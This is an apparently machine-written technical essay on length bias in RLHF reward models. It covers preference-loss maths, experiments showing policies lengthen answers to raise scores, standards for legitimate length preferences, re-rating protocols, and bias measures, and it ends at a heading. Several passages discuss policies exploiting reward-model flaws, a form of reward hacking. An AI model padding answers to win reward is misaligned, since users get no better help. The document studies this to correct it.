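# Length regularisation in reward models and its cost to accuracy on human preferences

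## How reward models come to favour long answers

A reward model is a neural network trained on human choices between answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score that should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train the policy, the language model that users talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard stage in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

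Reward models tend to score long answers higher than their content or the user's wishes justify. Researchers call this length bias, and a policy trained on such scores learns to write longer answers. Developers respond with length regularisation, which is any change to the data, the training loss or the score intended to weaken the reward model's dependence on length. A corrected reward model often agrees less well with human choices, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer.

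### From choices to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To turn such pairs into scores, most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$ and makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

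$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^{+})-R(x,y^{-})\big),$$

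where $y^{+}$ is the chosen answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. The usual test of the result is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even though its training loss has no length term, because the loss falls whenever the score picks up any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Suppose the score includes a term $w$ times the length of the answer. During training, each pair in which the chosen answer is longer pushes $w$ up, and each pair in which it is shorter pushes $w$ down. The push is stronger when the lengths differ more and when the model predicts the choice badly. If the chosen answer is longer in most pairs, $w$ will tend to settle above zero unless other features account for the choices.

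The comparisons alone cannot determine whether $w$ should be above zero. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data. A feature that merely accompanies quality can therefore look exactly like one that people care about, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help.

### From scores to a policy

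The policy usually starts as a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method in the early work, samples answers from the policy, scores them, and changes the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now widespread, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes each one more or less probable according to how many of the group's standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's mean.

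Both methods commonly carry a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy $\pi$ close to its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With strength $\beta$, the training objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

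$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward, a slight bias in the scores can become a large one in the answers. If two answers have equal merit but one scores 0.1 higher only because it is longer, then at $\beta = 0.04$, an ordinary setting, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by $e^{2.5}$, or about twelve.

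*Cliff* (2026) shows that when GRPO is trained with a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, answers lengthen exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. With a learned score, the corresponding quantity is the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. If it is positive, longer answers tend to score above average, and the update favours them.

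A reward model can also affect outputs without any training of the policy. In best-of-n selection, one samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters, so the procedure is an easy way to see which answers a reward model favours.

### A slight imbalance and a strong correlation

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed study of how length passes through this pipeline. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. RLCD is synthetic. A language model writes both answers to a conversation under different instructions, for example one asking for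 unhelpful output, and the instructions determine which answer is labelled as better.

The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing that the longer answer was the chosen one. Eight answers were then drawn for each prompt to measure how closely the trained model's scores rose with length within each set.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always guessing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
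| Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Same-prompt reward–length correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Reward model scores favour long answers much more strongly than the human preference data do. The gap is widest on WebGPT, where human choices are closest to an even split between longer and shorter answers and the correlation between length and score is highest, at 0.72. At that correlation, a linear fit on length alone would account for about half the variation in scores among answers to one prompt. On the same dataset, the reward model beat the length guess by less than six percentage points. These results are connected, because a model that has learned little besides length will give scores that vary mostly with length, even if length is a weak guide to human preferences.

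The course of training supports this. Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five epochs (passes through the data). For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the gap over all epochs but the first. They treated this average as the model's confidence, grouped the pairs by it, and computed how often the longer answer was the chosen one in each group. Most pairs had a confidence near zero, so the models had learned almost nothing from them. Among the rest, the share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen rose almost in proportion to confidence. The models usually scored the longer answer higher when they were confident and right, and did so in the great majority of cases when they were confident and wrong.

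Their explanation is that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the choice, has an outsized effect on what the model learns. This fits the plots, but the plots show only an association. Long answers also tend to contain more detail, and the models may have responded partly to that. Balancing the lengths in the training pairs did not reliably remove the correlation, which suggests that the number of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen is only part of the cause.

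The same team also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so this result is expected if the preferences determine the direction of the bias. Neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor PPO leads to long answers on every dataset.

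### How much of the improvement was length

Training policies against the three helpfulness reward models lengthened the answers every time, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The scores also rose. To find out how much of the rise was due to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. If a policy had learned to write better answers of a given length, scores would rise within the bins. Such gains made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The rest came from answers moving into bins for longer lengths.

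The figures for WebGPT and Stack are uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that the length bins before and after hardly overlapped. A second set of runs with three times the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%, 57% and 19%. The datasets stayed in the same order, although the exact shares changed. Stack's high share may be partly because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length, which left less to gain by writing more.

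The most striking experiment dispensed with the reward model altogether. The team ran PPO on a reward that looked only at length,

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly the target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD). They compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. As a check they also let the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate over the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

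| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the win rates in the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that counts tokens. On WebGPT, the formula did as well with answers half as long.

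The judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and such judges may themselves favour length. But that cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-only policy's answer and won no more often than chance. The policy's answers must have improved in some way other than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetition and padding would move the policy far from its starting model, so it would incur the least penalty by reaching the target length with a fuller description. The policy's poor results on RLCD without the penalty are consistent with this explanation, though nobody tested the mechanism directly.

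### Newer reward models

These experiments used small models and reward models that would count as weak today, but studies from 2026 still find the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured significant length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, although on school mathematics the four newer ones erred in the opposite direction, marking down correct answers that were wordy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that one open reward model from 2024 was right on 95.1% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% of pairs where it was shorter, while another showed almost no gap. The bias also still affects policies. When Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO against a leading 2025 reward model in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*,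 answers doubled in length.

### Two readings

A reward model's preference for long answers can be interpreted in two ways, and most disagreements about length regularisation stem from this difference. The first interpretation is length exploitation, in which the policy takes advantage of a flaw in the reward model, raising its score by writing more without serving the user better. The second is a legitimate length preference, in which length is a proxy for things people want, such as detail or a worked explanation, and the user would endorse the preference on reflection. Singhal and colleagues lean towards the first but allow that longer answers may be more informative.

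Sample outputs from the WebGPT policy show that PPO can lengthen an answer with or without improving it. Asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the policy before PPO gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it added safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. This answer was longer but no better. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the earlier policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. The later policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and also discussed the other options.

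Longer answers can be more complete and also more likely to contain errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward comes from checking answers against a list of criteria, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. The longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require an answer to include something, but they also made more claims, each with some chance of being false. The paper reports these as correlations and does not claim that length caused either.

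Growth in length alone is poor evidence of exploitation, because responses sometimes lengthen for reasons other than the reward model's bias towards length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, describes responses that lengthened quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so it could not have favoured the extra reasoning.

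Reducing a reward model's preference for length can raise or lower its pairwise accuracy, depending on the reason for that preference. If it is only bias, reducing it corrects mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen and loses little accuracy elsewhere. If length is a proxy for content, the same change turns correct predictions into errors on pairs where the longer answer was chosen. Those pairs were the majority in all three of the 2023 datasets, so a correction that treats every preference for length as bias risks reducing accuracy on the larger group.

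## Deciding which preferences for length to keep

Before correcting a reward model for length, developers have to decide which length preferences are legitimate, so that the correction keeps those and removes the rest. A correction that also removes legitimate preferences, or makes the model favour short answers for no good reason, is an overcorrection. Identifying the legitimate preferences is difficult because a preference pair records which answer the rater chose but not why.

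### Reasons for a choice

Raters can have good or bad reasons for choosing either answer.

| | Why the longer answer | Why the shorter answer | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asked for detail or for a stated length | The user asked for a brief answer | Yes |
| Task | A tutorial or a proof needs room | A headline or a yes-or-no question does not | Yes |
| Content | The extra text contains something the user can use | The extra text is wrong, repetitive or beside the point | Yes |
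| Appearance | Length looked like effort or expertise | The short answer was quicker to judge or sounded surer | No |

Raters are most tempted to judge by appearance when checking the content would take a long time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to choose between pieces of legal work written by a language model. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the team suspects that some of this speed came from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

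Raters can also choose the shorter answer for bad reasons, though these get less attention. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. A rater who likes to be told they are right would tend to pick the shorter response here, and the label would look like a preference for brevity. This is only a possibility, because the study did not have raters choose between the responses.

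Suppose someone asks why their bread came out dense. The shorter answer says the dough probably needed longer to rise. The longer one adds that old yeast or too much flour also makes bread dense, and explains how to tell which was the cause. A rater who picks the longer answer is choosing it for its content, so a length correction should preserve that preference.

Someone else asks how to restart a router. The shorter answer is to unplug it, wait ten seconds and plug it in again. The longer answer gives the same instruction, but adds a reassurance that this happens to everyone at the start and a wish for a pleasant day at the end. If the rater picks the longer answer, they have probably mistaken the extra words for effort or care. The user learns nothing from those words, so a length correction should remove the preference.

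If the user instead wants a friendly note of about sixty words to leave for guests in a holiday flat, the longer of the same two router answers is now the better one. A rule based only on the answers must get one of the two cases wrong, because the texts and their difference in length are the same in both.

Real pairs usually mix useful detail with padding. A long answer may contain one useful addition and several sentences of padding, and the rater has to accept or reject it as a whole.

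### Why the choices alone cannot settle it

A causal diagram makes the difficulty more precise by separating two paths from length to the rater's choice. The first runs through useful content, because a longer answer has room for more of it and content influences the choice. A preference for length that arises this way reflects quality. The second path is direct and represents the effect of word count itself, which can look like effort or put the rater off. The prompt affects length, content and choice, since it influences how long answers are, what content is useful and how much the user is willing to read.

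A preference dataset contains the answers and the choice, but no record of how much useful content each answer has. Suppose that a rater gives weight $a$ to each useful point and weight $b$ to every hundred words, so that

$$P(\text{longer answer chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta \ell),$$

where $\Delta c$ is the number of extra points and $\Delta \ell$ the number of extra words in hundreds. Suppose also that every extra hundred words in the dataset bring two useful points. Then $\Delta c = 2\Delta \ell$, the probability becomes $\sigma((2a+b)\,\Delta\ell)$, and the choices determine only the sum $2a+b$. If that sum is 0.6, the following raters would all produce the same data.

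| Weights | 100 extra words with two useful points | 100 words of padding | Two extra points at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.3,\ b=0$ | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| $a=0.15,\ b=0.3$ | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| $a=0,\ b=0.6$ | 65% | 65% | 50% |

The rater in the top row cares only about content, and the one in the bottom row cares only about length. They would choose differently only on pairs that are not in the dataset. In real data the ratio of content to words varies, so a reward model that recognised useful content could fit the choices somewhat better than one that used only length. But the gain is small when content and length nearly always rise together.

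Lamparth and colleagues point out this ambiguity in preference data and use length as their main example of a mixed feature. Length contributes to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with hedging, flattery and wordiness. Separating the good effect from the bad ones requires an intervention (such as editing the answers and asking for preferences again), trusted labels or strong assumptions.

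### Standards for a legitimate preference

The simplest standard is that scores should have no correlation with length. This is easy to measure and to train towards directly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, do roughly this by training the score to be uncorrelated with a curve fitted to its dependence on length. Yet they concede in their limitations section that the right correlation may not be zero. People often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some prompts ask for long answers.

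Requiring scores to be uncorrelated with length does more harm the more closely length tracks quality. If what users want has a correlation of $\rho$ with length, such a score can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with what users want. This maximum is 0.95 at $\rho = 0.3$, which is tolerable, but falls to 0.8 at $\rho = 0.6$.

Zhao and colleagues defend the loss of accuracy on pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. They argue that a model could get every such pair right by ranking answers by length alone, so some of the accuracy on these pairs never reflected an understanding of the answers. This fairly describes the router pair but not the bread pair, and an accuracy figure for the whole group does not distinguish between the two cases.

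A more careful standard allows reward to correlate with length, but not when the substance of an answer stays the same. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, and they say explicitly that they do not aim for "global length neutrality". To test this, they gave each school mathematics problem to a small language model a hundred times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the same model write a wordier version of the correct one. The correct, incorrect and wordier solutions averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or wordy.

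Read literally, the standard forbids a reward model to score the 171-word solution above the 477-word one, although many users would welcome the shorter one. The test, however, allows a preference for brevity as long as it does not change how often the correct solution outscores the wrong one. Outside mathematics, correctness is too coarse to be the only thing held fixed, since both answers about the bread are correct but the longer one is better.

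Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a finer division. They split the quality that a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts,

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x).$$

The first part, desirability, is the chance that the judge accepts the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and by definition does not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with an entropy measure. On this account, length affects the judgement mainly because longer answers hold more information.

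Their experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge, broadly fit this. Pasting the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, lowered the win rate against the ordinary answer to below 50%. Answers to a prompt asking for detail beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. When GPT-4 wrote to set lengths, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 21% at about 146 words to 71% at about 708, then fell to 67% at 913, whereas a preference for length alone would have kept raising it.

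The split is less helpful for sorting individual pairs, because entropy counts new material whether or not it is useful. Hu and colleagues also tested answers full of broad, unrelated detail. These lost heavily, which they attribute to low desirability. The usefulness of the extra material to the user matters most for a correction, but it is counted under desirability, the term that is supposed to have nothing to do with length.

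Lamparth and colleagues offer a general definition. Take a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ of an answer, such as its length, its confidence and its degree of flattery, and let $R$ be the true reward. Feature $i$ is spurious if it adds nothing once the prompt and the other features are known, which amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big].$$

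A feature that is not spurious under this definition is structurally relevant. The definition is exact, but whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If the list includes a measure of useful content, length may well be spurious for the question about the bread. If it contains only length, confidence and flattery, length will serve as a proxy for useful content and count as relevant. The team acknowledges that the definition treats each feature as a whole, so a feature that is partly informative and partly misleading counts as relevant. The definition also relies on $R$, which nobody observes.

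The same paper describes two ways a correction can go wrong. It can be too strong, which a weaker correction will fix, or it can remove something informative, which changing the strength will not generally fix. A developer who misjudges which preferences are legitimate makes the second kind of error.

Another approach lets the desired length vary with the query, as Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) do in the reward model of *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Similarly, the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements, ask raters to judge how succinct or verbose an answer is relative to the length its prompt calls for, so answers of equal length to different prompts can receive different ratings. This approach handles the request for a note to guests correctly, but it cannot distinguish a padded answer from a substantive one when both have the same length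 and respond to the same prompt.

Combining the last idea with a broader version of Fein and colleagues' standard gives a rule that handles all the invented pairs. For a given prompt and fixed useful content, the score should depend on length only as far as the request or the task gives a reason. This rule keeps the bread preference because the content differs. It drops the router preference unless the user asks for a friendly note. The drawback is that someone has to judge what content is useful.

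### What human raters respond to

If human preferences for length were almost entirely preferences for content, developers could keep most of them. Several studies have tested this by holding length or content fixed, and the results depend a good deal on the task.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to control for length when comparing policies. Their policies wrote longer summaries than the human-written references, partly because raters preferred longer ones within the limit of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from which policies wrote the two summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that log to zero estimates the preference at equal length. At every length, the policy trained on human feedback still beat the one trained only on examples.

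For one model, whose summaries of news articles averaged 141 characters, an additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.63 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. Much of this gain may be legitimate, since a few more words can add an important fact to such a short summary. The regression cannot separate the two effects, because its length coefficient combines the value of added facts with any preference for longer text. Stiennon and colleagues note that a shorter or a longer summary might be better, depending on how one weighs conciseness against coverage, and they do not claim that the effect of length is merely bias.

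*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up on summaries of whole books, changed the instructions instead. It had raters treat each summary's length as its budget, so when they compared a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they judged which made better use of its space. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. The wording may not be the only reason, because summarising books is a different task from summarising news articles. The instruction also has a drawback for reward models, because a rater who thinks the reader needs the fuller summary must set that opinion aside.

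Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4 answers. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, raters preferred the concise answers 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62% of the time. Against answers of similar length, the figures were 30% and 56%. Matching lengths thus cut the gap from 51 points to about 26. This does not show that the half of the gap that disappeared was bias, since the longer comparison answers also contained more information. The comparison answers differed in more than length, because GPT-4 wrote the matched ones under a strict word limit.

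The clearest evidence that people value content apart from length comes from image descriptions. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had a language model lengthen short captions in two ways. One version merged in details from other people's captions of the same image. The other added only padding, turning three girls playing a video game into three girls "engaged in the activity of playing a video game together". Thirty participants then chose between descriptions, with the detailed and padded versions matched for length, and clearly preferred the detailed ones. Neither word frequency nor readability explained the result. Because length was matched, the comparison doesn't show how far padding alone can sway a rater.

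Kapur and colleagues also measured how well each description picked out its image from a set of 5,000. Longer captions were more specific when people had written them, but this relation was absent or slightly reversed in model-written descriptions. Length may therefore be a reasonable sign of substance in human writing but a poor one in model output. A rater who learned to rely on length from human writing would then also rely on it when judging model output, where it is less reliable.

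Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers has the largest estimate of how much of a preference is associated with length. A language model wrote each document at one of three quality levels, set by instructions about qualities such as depth and precision, and the lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 66.9% of comparisons. The better documents also tended to be longer, so the team regenerated the lower-quality document in 300 pairs to reverse which of the two was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge again. About 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, which would be about 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance in the full dataset.

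This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of all other differences between the documents stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful because a model asked for a longer document usually finds more to put in it, so the figure may include some preference for content. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the figure as bias, because good legal work often takes space to deal with exceptions. Still, even experienced professionals may rely on length when the material is long and hard to check. No figure from captions or contracts will transfer to an arbitrary preference dataset, so a developer needs to sample their own.

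### Re-rating a sample

The sample should consist mostly of pairs with a large difference in length, because these most affect how much the reward model learns to depend on length. It needs both pairs in which the longer answer was chosen and pairs in which the shorter one was, with similar length differences in the two groups. Two hundred pairs from each group are enough to estimate the share of overturned choices in that group to within about seven percentage points at 95% confidence. Drawing the pairs at random within each group matters more than adding further pairs.

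New raters should work without seeing the original label. They first read only the prompt and state how long a good answer would be, so that the answers cannot influence their view of what the user asked for. They then choose an answer, and finally mark any passage in the longer answer that would be useful to the user and is missing from the shorter one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is a useful example of how to keep these judgements separate, since its guidelines count an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich detail. It is also worth asking raters which answer made better use of its length, as in the book study, but this question should not replace the overall choice.

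An editor can cut the unmarked extra text from the longer answer, keeping it coherent, and a different rater can compare the result with the shorter answer. If the edited answer still wins, useful content accounts for the preference, but if it now loses, the preference depended on text that nobody could find a use for. This test doesn't work when the prompt asks for length or an expansive style, because the cuts remove something the user wanted.

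A few constructed pairs will show whether raters follow length. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests language models as judges, uses 50 pairs that set an answer against an expanded version with no new facts, and 25 that set a full answer against a version cut to about 40% of its length. The design suits human raters equally well. On the expanded pairs, a rater who goes by content will call a tie or lean towards the original, while one who goes by length will choose the expansion. Both will prefer the full answer to the cut one, so the cut pairs only identify raters who are not paying attention.

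Some disagreement with the original labels is inevitable. In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the documents. An overturned label is therefore weak evidence about any single pair, and it is more useful to compare how often labels are overturned in each group. If new raters overturn 30% of the choices in both groups, the labels are noisy but not obviously biased towards longer or shorter answers. If they overturn 40% of longer-chosen pairs and 20% of shorter-chosen ones, the original raters probably gave length too much credit. The reverse pattern would mean that the original raters favoured short answers too much, and a length penalty would increase that bias.

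How to treat disagreement among the new raters depends on its cause. If they disagree about how long the answer should be before they have seen one, the prompt leaves the length open and users probably disagree too. Recording the split is then more honest than forcing a single label. If they agree on the length but not on whether a passage is useful, the pair may need a rater who knows the subject. Pairs on which they agree about both can serve as a held-out test set, with each preference for length labelled with a reason and a judgement about whether the corrected reward model should keep it.

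## Measuring reliance on length and predicting the cost of removing it

Researchers measure a reward model's reliance on length in several ways. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, even on whether it favours long or short answers, and none shows how much a correction would reduce accuracy. Researchers can calculate a correction's effect on pairwise accuracy with simple arithmetic and roughly estimate its effect on the trained policy with a linear model.

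### Correlation over all prompts

The simplest measure is the pooled reward–length correlation. It puts the answers to many prompts into one group and computes Pearson's coefficient between the score $R$ and the length $\ell$:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\ell)}{\operatorname{SD}(R)\,\operatorname{SD}(\ell)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores and lengths, so it detects any consistent rise, straight or curved, and is less influenced by a few very long answers. Both coefficients can be close to zero for a reward model that strongly favours answers of medium length, because the rise in score up to that length and the fall beyond it cancel out.

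Pooling also mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(R,\ell \mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big).$$

The first term on the right compares answers to the same prompt. The second compares prompts, and is positive if prompts that get long answers also get high scores.

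The policy depends only on how rewards compare within a prompt. If a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is multiplied by the same constant for each answer, and their relative odds stay the same. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry loss does not change either, so preference data do not determine the amount added.

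Suppose one prompt has answers of 40 and 60 words that score 1.2 and 1.0, and another has answers of 240 and 260 words that score 3.2 and 3.0. The pooled correlation between length and score is 0.98, yet the reward model scores the shorter answer higher for both prompts.

### Correlation among answers to the same prompt

The alternative is to sample several answers to each prompt, compute the correlation separately for each prompt, and average the results. This comes much closer to what best-of-n and reinforcement learning act on. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, when the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only slightly, the change in average length is approximately

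$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[\ell \mid x]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ell \mid x] \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\ell \mid x)}{\beta} = \frac{r_x\,\operatorname{SD}(R \mid x)\,\operatorname{SD}(\ell \mid x)}{\beta},$$

where $r_x$ is the correlation among answers to prompt $x$. The correlation determines the direction of the change, but its size also depends on how widely the scores and lengths vary. Score scales differ a great deal between reward models. On RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between the two of 2.8 points for one model and 10.7 for another. At the same correlation and the same $\beta$, the model with the larger scale would probably lengthen answers more. GRPO removes most of this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a rank correlation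 suits it best.

A correction can nearly eliminate the pooled correlation without reducing the same-prompt correlation. Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, then applied a published correction that fits one curve of score against length over all prompts. The average size of the pooled correlation, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but that of the same-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The four newer reward models all ended with negative same-prompt correlations, and one went from +0.088 to −0.228. Best-of-n selection with that model would have slightly favoured long answers before the correction and more strongly favoured short ones after it.

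The number of answers per prompt affects how precisely each prompt's correlation can be estimated. With eight answers, as in the 2023 experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the correlation for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.38 if the true value is zero. The average over 500 such prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is precise even though the individual values are mostly noise. A preference for long tutorials and a preference for short headlines can cancel out to an average near zero, so it helps to report the average separately for different kinds of request.

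### Lengthening an answer while keeping it correct

Neither correlation can show that a reward model responds to length itself, since the longer answers to a prompt may be better. Showing this requires a test that changes an answer's length and keeps the rest as constant as possible. Fein and colleagues do this with school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, holding correctness constant.

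The reward model compares each incorrect solution first with a concise correct solution and then with a wordy rewrite of that correct solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the rewrite when prompted to explain more, detail each step and add context without changing the answer. Because the concise and incorrect solutions have similar lengths, accuracy on the first comparison mainly reflects how well the reward model distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. Any change in accuracy on the second comparison is due to the rewriting.

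The table shows the results alongside the two correlations for the same reward models. The pooled correlations are rank correlations on RewardBench2, and the same-prompt correlations are Pearson correlations on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Same-prompt correlation | Accuracy, concise solution | Accuracy, wordy solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
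| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model performs at chance when the solutions have similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is wordy therefore reflects almost no mathematical ability, and it would have looked competent on a test set where correct answers happened to be longer. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution becomes wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for long answers.

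Different measures of length bias can give very different results for the same model. AllenAI-Llama-8B favours long answers by its pooled correlation, slightly favours short ones by its same-prompt correlation, and on GSM8K scores an incorrect solution above a correct but wordy one 44% of the time. These figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different tasks, but none of them measures the model's length bias in general. When Fein and colleagues used the GSM8K solutions to build a correction for this model, its pooled correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, so by that measure alone the correction made the bias worse.

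The rewriting instruction asks for more explanation, so a higher score for the wordy version could be partly legitimate. A lower score could be too, if the small model introduced mistakes. The test also lacks a wordy incorrect solution. Adding one would let a developer see whether the reward model lowers the scores of all wordy solutions equally, which would leave its judgement intact among solutions of similar length, or whether length makes it worse at recognising errors.

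Rewriting can also make unintended changes to an answer, and *RATE* (2024) proposes a way to remove their effect. A language model rewrites the answer to change the attribute under study, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so that both texts have the side effects of rewriting. In one example, the attribute is whether an answer begins with a vowel. The original answer did, contained typos, and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant and the second with a vowel again, and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but the difference came from the typos, which the rewriting had removed.

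According to *RATE*, much of the reported length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of simpler evaluations. This is a good reason to distrust estimates from a single rewrite, though the finding may not hold for reward models the paper did not test. On GSM8K, the same precaution would be to have the language model rewrite each wordy solution to make it concise again. If these versions scored about as well as the concise originals, rewriting itself would have had little effect on the scores.

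### Accuracy on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs

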